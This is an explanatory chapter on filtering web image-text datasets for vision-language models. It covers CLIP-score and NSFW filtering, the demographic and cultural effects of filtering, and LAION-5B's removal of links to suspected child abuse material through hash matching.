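The best network also starts from OpenAI's CLIP weights, so it still depends on WebImageText. Those weights add little, since ImageNet accuracy in the same kind of trial was 67.4% without them and 67.8% with them. Fang and colleagues then trained a filter from scratch on only public data, using CC12M, CC3M and 15 million pairs from Shutterstock. The model trained on the data it selected reached 59.1%, compared with 57.8% when OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was the filter. A builder can therefore avoid depending on WebImageText, but will depend instead on whatever rules and habits produced the captions in those three sets.

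Filtering with OpenAI's models was still standard in 2025. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) called using ViT-L/14 for this "the common approach". Meta instead chose keyword lists for MetaCLIP 2 that year. The LAION datasets were still widely used in 2026, so LAION's old thresholds still affect new models.

### Whose pairs the filter drops

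In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Rachel Hong and three colleagues examined what a CLIP filter removes. They scored the 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool with ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million pairs. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept. CommonPool doesn't label the people in it, so they inferred the groups from words in the captions, software that labels faces, and the websites the images came from.

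Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Identity words did not in themselves make captions less likely to pass. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, partly because the words are English.

For the images, the researchers ran a random 100,000 through Amazon's Rekognition software and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. It labeled 42.1% more of these images as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. A second method, which compared CLIP embeddings with a database of people who had reported their own gender, gave pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women. Images of girls passed more often than images of boys for people under 20, but images of men passed more often for people in their sixties.

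Hong and her colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which groups that start with fewer pairs also lose a larger share of them. The pattern fits their results for gender but not for race. Images that the second method labeled white made up two thirds of the sample but had the second-lowest pass rate, above only Asian faces, while Black faces had the highest.

The largest gap in pass rates was between languages. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 and had a pass rate of 48%. The filter kept 30% of the sample overall, so captions in other languages must have passed only about 20% of the time, and the English share must have risen to about 57%. This is expected, since OpenAI trained its model on English text. The paper extends the finding to the multilingual part of LAION-5B, but LAION used a multilingual model and a lower threshold there, so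 the gap may be different.

The filter changes the makeup of the dataset, but these figures don't prove that it selects images based on the people in them. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text, so more of their images would pass the filter because the captions are better.

### Stock photos, worksheets and explicit captions

A CLIP score measures whether a caption fits its image, but not who owns the image or whether it is fit to use. In the same audit, pairs from stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, 20 percentage points above the next. Stock-photo companies presumably write literal descriptions so that customers can find the pictures. Some of the images were thumbnails without watermarks. Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where teachers sell each other worksheets, was also among the 20 websites with the highest pass rates,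 and the pass rate for *The New York Times* was well above average.

The classifiers that DataComp's builders used to clean CommonPool had already missed the explicit material in the audit. The researchers looked up the websites of about 400,000 pairs in a database from the internet company Cloudflare. They found 4,104 pairs from sites in categories such as pornography or violence, and 1,038 of these passed the CLIP filter. They read the captions and judged 211 to be sexually explicit, and 11 of those passed the filter.

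At these rates, about 33 million pairs from such sites would pass in the full set of 12.8 billion, about 350,000 of them with explicit captions. The second estimate is very rough because it is based on only 11 cases. It probably also undercounts explicit pairs, because the researchers read only English captions from those sites and did not look at the images, so they would have missed a pornographic picture with an accurate, mildly worded caption.

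### What filtering does to cultural coverage

Dropping every caption that isn't in English is a simple filter, and it raises accuracy on the tests that most papers report. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured how much it hurts performance on other tests. They trained SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP with a different loss, on three versions of Google's WebLI dataset: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained each model for 10 billion examples.

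| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Household objects worldwide (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks worldwide (GLDv2) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Country where a photo was taken (GeoDE, 25 examples per country) | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. On Dollar Street, it recognized 29.9% of objects from the poorest homes and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on the translated data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. Training on the untranslated data barely changed overall accuracy on Dollar Street, probably because the test uses English category names. A builder whose users search in English may have to translate the non-English captions to benefit fully from their images.

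Switching datasets during training partly avoids the trade-off. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on the translated data for five sixths of the time and then on English pairs. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, practically the same as the English-only model. On landmarks it scored 45.9%, two points above English-only training but well below the 49.5% reached without the switch. The reverse order lost about two points on ImageNet.

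Filtering by quality has a similar cost even when all the captions are English. Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion pairs, called WebLI-100B, and drew three English sets of 5 billion pairs from it: a random sample, a set filtered with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and a set filtered with a model they had trained themselves on web data. These are the average accuracies for the first two, on standard Western-oriented tests and on tests of cultural diversity:

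| | After 1 billion examples | After 30 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Western-oriented tests, random English pairs | 68.5% | 76.8% |
| Western-oriented tests, CLIP-filtered pairs | 71.9% | 77.9% |
| Cultural tests, random English pairs | 39.2% | 50.5% |
| Cultural tests, CLIP-filtered pairs | 38.4% | 45.0% |

With a short training run, the filter raises scores on the Western-oriented tests by 3.4 points and lowers scores on the cultural ones by 0.8. With a long run, the gain shrinks to 1.1 points and the loss grows to 5.5. A university group that has the compute to train on a billion examples therefore has good reason to filter strictly, but a company that trains for much longer would lose a lot of cultural coverage for very little accuracy.

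OpenAI's model isn't the only filter that causes this problem. The set chosen by the researchers' own filter did even worse, scoring 38.2% on the cultural tests after 30 billion examples. On landmarks it scored 29.8%, compared with 55.8% for the random sample.

"Cultural diversity" is a broad name for what these tests measure, though. In half of them, the model has to identify which country or region a photo comes from, and these tests account for most of the loss from CLIP filtering, at 8 to 10 points each. The loss was only 1 to 2 points on recognizing household objects and landmarks from around the world. That may be acceptable for a product search engine, but if a model is meant to tell a Nigerian kitchen from an Indonesian one, it would be better to start with a loose threshold and compare pass rates by language and country before tightening it.

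## Filtering sexual, violent and hateful content

A pornographic picture with an accurate caption gets a high CLIP score, so dataset builders who want to exclude such pictures need another filter. Most of these filters are classifiers that score each image or caption. Images and captions need separate classifiers, because either can be explicit or hateful when the other is harmless.

### Scoring an image from its embedding

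LAION's NSFW classifier is a small neural network that takes an image's CLIP embedding and returns the NSFW score. LAION had already computed ViT-L/14 embeddings of its images, which took 32 A100 processors about a week. Since CLIP gives similar images similar embeddings, the network only has to learn which embeddings belong to explicit images. Running it on billions of images therefore takes little compute, and anyone who has the embeddings can try a different classifier without downloading the images again.

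Schuhmann and colleagues collected training examples by searching LAION-400M for images whose embeddings were close to those of keywords in five categories: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai (pornographic anime) and sexy. They added pictures from two art collections, for a total of about 682,000 images. They labeled neutral pictures and drawings as safe and the other three categories as NSFW. Because they used CLIP to find most of the examples, its associations with a word like "sexy" helped determine what the classifier learned to flag.

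LAION first used these examples to train an ordinary image classifier. In a test on 1,000 hand-checked images per category, it caught 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. LAION then switched to the CLIP-based model. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an audit of hateful captions, cites an accuracy of 96.1% for that model on 3,000 hand-labeled images. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a filter, because if 3% of a sample is explicit, a classifier that never flags anything is right 97% of the time. A builder needs to know the share of explicit images that the classifier misses and the share of harmless ones that it flags.

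### Q16 and other disturbing images

An NSFW score doesn't cover swastikas or photos of torture, so LAION also used Q16, a method that Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) introduced in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. Q16 is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. That question is whether any of the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety if someone viewed them directly.

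Q16 learns from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people rated as morally good or bad. The method starts from two sentences, one saying that the image is about something positive and the other that it is about something negative. CLIP's text encoder turns them into two embeddings. Training then adjusts these two embeddings, and nothing else in CLIP, until the badly rated pictures are closer to the negative one and the well-rated pictures to the positive one. If a new image has cosine similarity $s_-$ to the negative embedding and $s_+$ to the positive one, the estimated probability that it is inappropriate is

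$$P = \frac{e^{s_-}}{e^{s_-} + e^{s_+}}$$

With CLIP, sixty rated pictures were enough for an accuracy above 90%, and the full training set of 1,506 gave 96.3%. Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photos reached at most 85% with the same ratings. CLIP presumably does better because its training data included so much disturbing material with captions that describe it. If so, a CLIP model trained only on thoroughly cleaned data would make a worse filter.

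When Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on ImageNet, it flagged 40,501 of 1.33 million images, or 3%. The most common categories were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and 397 of the flagged images were of spiders. But Q16 also flagged Nazi symbols, people in Ku Klux Klan uniforms, and misogynistic images that an earlier manual survey had missed. In LAION-5B, it flagged pornography, weapons and racism, and possibly also Halloween costumes and pictures from films and comics.

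Deleting everything Q16 flags would remove many harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues advise against this, noting that Q16 may mostly reflect the moral views of the people who rated the pictures. They recommend that dataset builders examine and document what it finds.

### Blocklists, toxicity scores and Google's detectors

The simplest text filter is a blocklist, which drops a pair if its caption or web address contains a forbidden term. It needs neither a model nor the images, but it makes crude mistakes. If it matches parts of words, "sex" blocks Essex and "rape" blocks grapes. If it matches only whole words, deliberate misspellings get through. It also blocks news reports about a slur along with uses of the slur. C4, a large collection of web text, was filtered with a blocklist, and Schramowski and colleagues cite an audit showing that C4's cleaning removed texts from and about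 minorities.

A toxicity classifier scores the whole caption instead. The open-source toolkit pysentimiento, for example, separately estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, targeted at a specific group or person, and aggressive. It scored a LAION caption claiming that Biden's spending would go to "Illegal Immigrants" at 0.90 for hateful but 0.02 for targeted. The dataset's builder has to decide whether a political headline like that belongs in the training set.

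For CC3M, the predecessor of CC12M, Google excluded images that triggered pornography or profanity detectors and used its commercial language software to check the text for the same content. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), an audit of LAION-400M, quotes Google's description of this filtering. Google says the image step discarded more than 65% of the candidates, but that figure also includes images that failed the rules on size and shape.

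Changpinyo and colleagues loosened this pipeline for CC12M but kept the pornography detectors. LAION avoided commercial detectors so that its whole process would be open source. Outsiders can therefore test LAION's classifiers on their own images, which they can't do with CC12M's detectors.

### Choosing a threshold

Filtering by a classifier's score between 0 and 1 requires a threshold, and LAION recommended 0.5. Suppose a pool of 5 billion pairs has 100 million explicit images and 4.9 billion harmless ones. The error rates in this table are hypothetical.

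| Remove images scoring above | Explicit images missed | Harmless images flagged | Explicit images left in | Harmless images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% | 0.3% | 15 million | 14.7 million |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2% | 5 million | 98 million |
| 0.3 | 2% | 8% | 2 million | 392 million |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes 95 million explicit images and 98 million harmless ones, so more than half of what it removes is harmless, even though it correctly keeps 98% of harmless images. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 removes another 3 million explicit images and 294 million harmless ones, or 98 harmless images for each explicit one. Two million explicit images still get through.

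Losing 392 million harmless images, or 8% of them, may be a good trade for a CLIP builder with billions of pairs. By comparison, DataComp's best CLIP-score filter discarded 70% of the pool. The bigger problem is that the lost images aren't a random sample.

OpenAI chose the strict end of this range for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filters for violent and sexual images removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and that most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI reasoned that it could always teach a model something new later with more data, but that making a model forget is much harder.

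Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier. OpenAI says it started with a few hundred positive and negative examples per category. To reduce false alarms, people then labeled images the classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless. To find images the classifier had missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labeled data and noted which explicit images they tended to get wrong. It then searched the unlabeled data for similar images and had people label those too.

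### Why LAION tagged explicit images and kept them

The NSFW classifier flagged 3% of LAION-5B, around 175 million images. Schuhmann and colleagues left these images in for research and let users choose whether to include them. They point out that automatic filters let some harmful images through and remove some harmless ones. They asked users to state which flagged images they had trained on. LAION's search page let visitors switch the filters on and off and report what the filters had missed.

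The main objection is that LAION left the cleaning to users, who might not do it. Birhane and colleagues made this criticism in their audit of the earlier dataset, noting that LAION promised on its fundraising page at least a billion more pairs for every $5,000, while careful filtering takes far more money and labor. They suggested a license for non-commercial research only. LAION released LAION-5B under a license that permits commercial use, although it wrote in the dataset's documentation that nobody should put a model trained on the unfiltered data into production.

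LAION's advice about the tags is inconsistent too. The main text of the LAION-5B paper warns users not to rely on the tags to create a truly safe dataset, but an appendix says that the tags filter out "almost all the unsafe results" in the search tool and that this gives confidence in image generators trained on the data.

One clear advantage of tagging over deletion is that outsiders can check the classifier's mistakes. A builder could keep much of this benefit by publishing the filtered dataset as the default and giving researchers the flagged pairs on request. Neither option is available for illegal images, because a builder may not keep them. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline after researchers found suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B.

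### The 2021 audit of LAION-400M

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe began by typing ordinary words into LAION's public search page in September 2021, soon after the release of LAION-400M. Searches for "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Aunty", "Mummy" and "Latina" all returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some results showed rape, and others were edited pictures of female celebrities.

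The search page used CLIP to find matching images, so CLIP's associations could have pushed pornography to the top of the results. To check, the auditors found every image-text pair whose caption contained a given word and counted how many also had one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot", in the caption or web address. They then looked up how LAION had tagged these pairs. The older dataset used the labels "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" and "NSFW" instead of numerical scores.

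| Word in the caption | Pairs | Pairs that also had one of the seven terms | Of these, tagged "NSFW" | Of these, tagged "UNLIKELY" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 | 164 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 273 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 918 | 4,013 |

LAION had described its tags as cautious, meaning they would flag too much rather than too little, but fewer than 2% of the suspicious "Desi" pairs had the NSFW tag. The seven terms are a rough test because "hot" and "adult" often have innocent uses, so some of the untagged pairs were probably fine. But "hot" would have to be innocent in a very large number of captions to explain the whole gap.

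The auditors also found harmless pictures with offensive words in their captions, which an image classifier cannot detect. The CLIP filter can score such captions above accurate ones. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, a caption calling it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one describing a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold was 0.3, so only the second would have passed. For Barack Obama's official portrait, a caption repeating a conspiracy theory about his birthplace also scored higher than an accurate one. The auditors picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens.

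In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues write that the auditors' findings motivated them to improve the tags, and they added the numerical NSFW scores and Q16 tags to the new dataset. They agreed that models trained on the data without further curation could reinforce harmful stereotypes, and they advised against using the dataset in products. But they kept their policy of tagging, and noted that the auditors had acknowledged the value of an open dataset that outsiders can study.

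### Hateful captions in the larger dataset

The second audit, from 2023, tested whether a bigger dataset contains a larger share of hateful text. Birhane and colleagues drew 100,000 captions from each data file, which gave them 3.2 million from the 32 files of LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the 128 files of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They ran the captions through pysentimiento and counted those that scored above 0.5.

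The share of hateful captions was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, where it would amount to about 8 million captions. The second share is about 15% higher than the first, a difference of about 46 captions in every 100,000. The paper gives a more cautious increase of about 12%, based on comparing the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but dataset size alone doesn't explain it. A larger random sample from the same source would have the same share of hateful captions. LAION lowered its CLIP threshold for English from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two datasets, which Birhane and colleagues suggest as one possible cause. Another possible cause is that the larger crawl reached parts of the web with more hateful text. Expanding a dataset with the same sources and filters may not increase the share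 of hateful captions.

False alarms could also distort rates this low. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500, those errors would account for 0.2 percentage points, more than half of the total. Birhane and colleagues say they know of no research on how well the tool handles different varieties of English, and recommend repeating the test with other tools.

Birhane and colleagues found that filtering images alone leaves many hateful captions in the dataset. Among pairs with an NSFW score of at least 0.5, 6.25% had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But the second group is far larger. If 3% of the images are above the threshold, the filter removes about 190 hateful captions from every 100,000 pairs and leaves about 230. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but were paired with inoffensive pictures. The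 researchers therefore recommend filtering both images and text.

They also recommend publishing the raw scores from several detectors, along with examples of what different thresholds remove. A company building an image generator for children's stories could then filter more strictly than one building a generator for stock photos.

### Why removing explicit images also removes women

OpenAI found that its filters for DALL·E 2 could increase gender bias as a side effect. It trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered version produced images of men almost exclusively.

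To find out why, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. It also suggests that the classifiers may have been biased, flagging harmless pictures of women more readily than those of men.

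OpenAI corrected this by reweighting the images that remained. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a simple classifier, on top of a small CLIP model, to guess which dataset an image $x$ came from. The weight of each image is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being "unfiltered", the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the image counts four times in training.

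OpenAI explains reweighting with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, dogs make up only a third of what is left. A good estimate of the weights would be (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5 for a dog and (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75 for a cat. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split.

The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. A very powerful one could learn exactly which images the filter removes, and would then give all the remaining images the same weight. OpenAI wanted the classifier to detect only broad categories that had become rarer, such as pictures of women.

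After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. But reweighting only restores the proportions of the unfiltered data, including any existing bias, so the model would still show more male CEOs than female ones. Evening out groups further is a separate task, called balancing. Reweighting also can't restore variety, so if a filter removes every photo of women at the beach, no weighting of the remaining photos will teach the model what such scenes look like.

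OpenAI also loosened the filters for the next version of its generator. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. Both results concern image generators, but the same filters would change the mix of people in a CLIP dataset similarly.

### Words for queer people, and filters that remove men

Sexual content filters can affect some groups much more than they affect women. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023), a guide to checking how a dataset represents people, examined words for sexual identities in LAION-400M. It used one classifier to identify caption topics and another to find sexual content in the images. Many of these words occurred mostly with sexual topics. Even for "heterosexuality", the most common topic was "LGBT Porn".

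Removing the sexual content could therefore eliminate nearly half the occurrences of some identity words. Díaz and colleagues still consider filtering reasonable for an image generator, partly because websites often publish sexual pictures without the consent of the sex workers shown. They suggest rebalancing the data afterwards, or tagging the sexual captions so that a model can learn to recognize such content without producing it. They present the analysis as a toy example and don't report how accurate their classifiers were. If the topic classifier tends to label any mention of gay people as sexual, a better filter would remove fewer of these words.

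These losses can add up across filters. The CLIP-score filter in *Who's in and who's out?* also removed captions with words such as "gay" and "lesbian" at a higher rate, so a pipeline with both steps could reduce the same group's representation twice.

Filters for violent or hateful text probably shift the balance of groups in other directions. In their 2025 audit of LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues measured the tone of captions for different groups, though they didn't test any filters. Among non-neutral captions, 33% were negative for pictures of men, 21% for women and 40% for people whom their classifier labeled Middle Eastern. Among images whose captions had crime-related words, the Middle Eastern share was about three times as high as in the dataset overall, and the Black share was 51% higher. Dropping such captions would remove some harmful associations but also leave fewer pictures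 of groups that were already rare.

Counting words for groups of people in the captions before and after each filter is a quick way to notice such shifts. OpenAI counted them across hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes on its computing cluster. The count misses some shifts because many captions never mention the people in the picture, so a builder should also run a person classifier on a sample of the images.

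## Finding and removing illegal images

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess in most countries, so a dataset builder can't collect examples to train a classifier or review the images a classifier flags. Instead, child-protection organizations that are allowed to handle such images share fingerprints, or hashes, of known files. The builder compares these with the hashes of its own files and deletes any matches. LAION didn't apply this method, called hash matching, to LAION-5B until 2024.

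### LAION's own filter

Before releasing LAION-5B, LAION tried to remove illegal images by using a model to compare each image's embedding with those of forbidden terms, then dropping images that were too close to any term. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the filter's weaknesses in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Some of the terms were legal concepts, which an image model can't really recognize. Thiel thought the filter had caught some illegal images. But with help from a child-protection organization, he said, LAION could have filtered out all known illegal images during the crawl.

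LAION could have checked for known illegal images more effectively during the crawl than afterwards. Its machines had each image in memory, so they could have hashed it and discarded any match before saving anything. Afterwards, some of the links are dead or lead to a different file. Even during the crawl, hash matching would have missed some copies of known images.

LAION's staff knew the filter was imperfect. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* quotes a chat message in which LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, told a researcher that "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

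### Exact and perceptual hashes

A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. The two kinds of hash fail in different ways.

An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on every byte of a file, so identical files get the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, which makes an accidental match practically impossible. Comparing 5.85 billion images with 16.2 million listed hashes would produce about $3 \times 10^{-22}$ accidental matches on average. However, websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, and an exact hash misses every copy that differs from the listed file.

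A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. Here is a toy version. A program shrinks a photo of a lighthouse to a grid of 8 by 8 gray squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others. The result is a hash $h$ of 64 digits. If someone saves the photo again at lower quality, perhaps two of the digits change. The program compares two hashes by counting the digits that differ,

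$$d(h, h') = \sum_{i=1}^{64} |h_i - h'_i|$$

and reports a match if $d$ is no larger than some threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. The table shows the expected number of false matches for the same 5.85 billion images and 16.2 million listed hashes, assuming that unrelated pictures have random hashes.

| Digits allowed to differ | Chance that two unrelated pictures match | Expected false matches |
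|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.005 |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 225 |
| 6 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | about 430,000 |

Real systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, use longer hashes and make fewer mistakes than this toy example, but they have the same trade-off. A perceptual match is therefore grounds for strong suspicion, and someone with the legal authority to look at the image has to confirm it.

A perceptual hash can also miss a picture that has been altered enough, and neither kind of hash can recognize an image that isn't on a list of known images. Some child-protection groups have trained classifiers to detect new material, but a classifier's result is less certain than a match with a known file.

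### The Stanford report

Stanford began its investigation in September 2023. The researchers combined both kinds of hash with classifiers and searches for similar images (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). They did not view the images. An outside service fetched and hashed the files, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff can review such material, confirmed matches where it could. The team also reported the links to the Canadian Centre and to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, so that the images could be taken off the web (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

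The investigation found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organizations validated 1,008 (31%) of them. The other 2,218 weren't all false alarms, because reviewers sometimes couldn't tell, for example, whether the person in a picture was a minor.

The report concluded that anyone who had downloaded all of LAION-5B's images, even as late as 2023, had thousands of illegal ones. Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was sure of the legal consequences, because the laws target deliberate possession and weren't written for someone with a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion. People who build CLIP models face this problem as much as those who build image generators.

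### The withdrawal, and LAION's complaint

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline on December 19, 2023, a day before the report came out. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) said it had published its own filters and was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds and removes abuse images. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law also required that such data be deleted immediately.

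LAION later complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers normally tell the maker of a faulty product first, so that the maker can fix the fault before it becomes public. LAION argues that the delay left the links available for longer than necessary.

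The complaint seems fair about the delay, because LAION could have withdrawn the dataset in the autumn without knowing which entries were illegal. But its staff had discussed the risk since 2021, according to 404 Media, and LAION could have asked for hash lists at any time. Thiel also told Hendrix that the investigation started because someone outside Stanford suspected illegal content in the dataset and couldn't get anyone to act. He didn't say whom this person had contacted, and the first sample the person sent produced no matches.

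### Removing links without opening them

LAION keeps LAION-5B's list of links in a system that records every change. If it had deleted only the illegal entries, the record of changes would have become a public list of links to illegal images. Thiel had at first hoped that deleting those links would be enough, but this problem convinced him that the dataset needed a much larger overhaul.

In 2024, the Canadian Centre, the IWF and Thiel sent LAION hashes of known or suspected illegal images. A program compared them with the exact hashes LAION had computed in early 2023 to guard against swapped files, and deleted the matching entries. LAION therefore didn't need to visit any links. Nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, so LAION never received any illegal material. The IWF also sent hashes of web addresses, which let LAION check for listed addresses without being told what they were.

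LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries to keep the deleted links from standing out. It published the result on August 30, 2024, in two versions. Re-LAION-5B research leaves out the matches, along with pairs that had both a very high NSFW score and suspicious words in the caption. Child-protection organizations recommended which words to look for. Re-LAION-5B research-safe also drops everything with an NSFW score above 0.45, which removes most other sexual images. Both versions also omit links to some legal but private photos of children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

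Anyone starting a new dataset can use the same method with fewer gaps. The hashes are best computed during the download, and computing both kinds lets the builder check for altered copies too. A builder who keeps the hashes can repeat the comparison whenever the lists grow, even after the original links have stopped working.

### How 2,861 matches became 2,236 links

The matches came from three sources:

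| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total | about 16.2 million | 2,861 |

LAION gives the total of the three match counts as 2,236, but they add up to 2,861. The smaller number would make sense if it counts each link only once and the other 625 matches were links already found using another list. About one entry in 2.6 million was on a list.

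The sizes of the two releases are harder to reconcile. LAION says that the research version drops 1.121% of the pairs and the research-safe version 3.044%, and that Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167 pairs in total. It doesn't specify which version the total refers to. LAION apparently applied the percentages to a rounded size of 5.8 billion, which gives 65 million and 176 million removed pairs. Starting from the 5.85 billion pairs in the original gives these results:

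| | Research | Research-safe |
|---|---|---|
| Share removed | 1.121% | 3.044% |
| Pairs that should remain | 5.78 billion | 5.67 billion |
| Excess over the stated total | 258 million | 145 million |

The stated total fits neither version. It is 5.5% below the original size, so at least 145 million pairs are missing for some other reason. LAION may have dropped entries for which it had no hash, such as images that were already offline in early 2023. That would fit its statement that the new dataset contains only entries it has checked against the lists, but LAION doesn't mention dropping entries for this reason. Researchers who train on Re-LAION-5B should report which version they used and count the pairs themselves.

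### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM. It sometimes limits this claim to material that the IWF and the Canadian Centre knew about in July 2024. Elsewhere it applies the number to all suspected links in the original LAION-5B and says this refutes estimates of many thousands. It argues that many of the matched links are probably dead, so the number that still led to illegal images must be lower.

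Matching images against a list of known illegal ones can't show that a dataset is free of illegal images, because it misses any that nobody has listed. LAION's check couldn't rule out listed images either, since it compared only exact hashes and would have missed a resized copy.

LAION's own figures suggest that this happened often. The lists from the Canadian Centre and the IWF held 16.2 million hashes but matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links that LAION removed. At least 1,089 links, almost half, must therefore have matched only Stanford's 3,114 hashes. Stanford had used perceptual hashes in its search, so many of these files were probably altered copies of known images.

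The number of matches also depended on which list LAION used. The IWF's first list of 1.5 million image hashes produced 11 matches, and a broader list of 2.2 million produced 17.

Stanford's count of 3,226 suspected items also exceeds LAION's supposed maximum by 990, and at least 1,400 of the 3,114 hashes Stanford supplied matched nothing. LAION does not explain the discrepancy. Some of those items may have been false alarms. In other cases, the file behind a link may have changed between early 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and Stanford's investigation later that year.

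LAION subtracts Stanford's 1,008 validated items from the 2,236 matched links to estimate that 1,228 links were dead. This estimate is valid only if Stanford tried all 2,236 links. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that Stanford examined about 32 million entries, or roughly 0.5% of the dataset, and considered its own count "a significant undercount."

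Stanford had picked the entries it considered most suspicious, so multiplying 1,008 by 200 to cover the rest of the dataset would also be wrong. About 30% of the links Thiel's team checked were already dead. If illegal images were as common behind the dead links as behind the working ones, the true number would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times what the team found. In his interview with Hendrix, Thiel said the true number was likely 30 to 50% higher than the team's count, though his gut feeling was that it could be two to five times as high. Two to five times the number of validated items would be roughly 2,000 to 5,000. LAION's 2,236 is near the bottom of that range and is better understood as the number of exact matches with a few particular lists in 2024.

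### Old copies, derived datasets and trained models

LAION has asked people who have old copies of LAION-5B to switch to the new version, or to compare the two lists and delete everything missing from the new one. They can do this without opening any links, but LAION can't force them to and can't know who has a copy.

Datasets derived from LAION-5B have the same problem. The comparison works only for those that kept the original links or some other identifier. A project that renamed the images and discarded the links would have to hash its own files and find a partner with access to a list to check them against.

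A trained model is the hardest to fix, because deleting an image from the dataset doesn't undo what the model learned from it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION for significant improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. Runway had removed one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement. A researcher had asked Runway a few days earlier why it was still available, but Runway described the removal as routine retirement of old models. By then other people had been building on that version for nearly two years, and Thiel estimated in 2023 that thousands of models were probably based on it.

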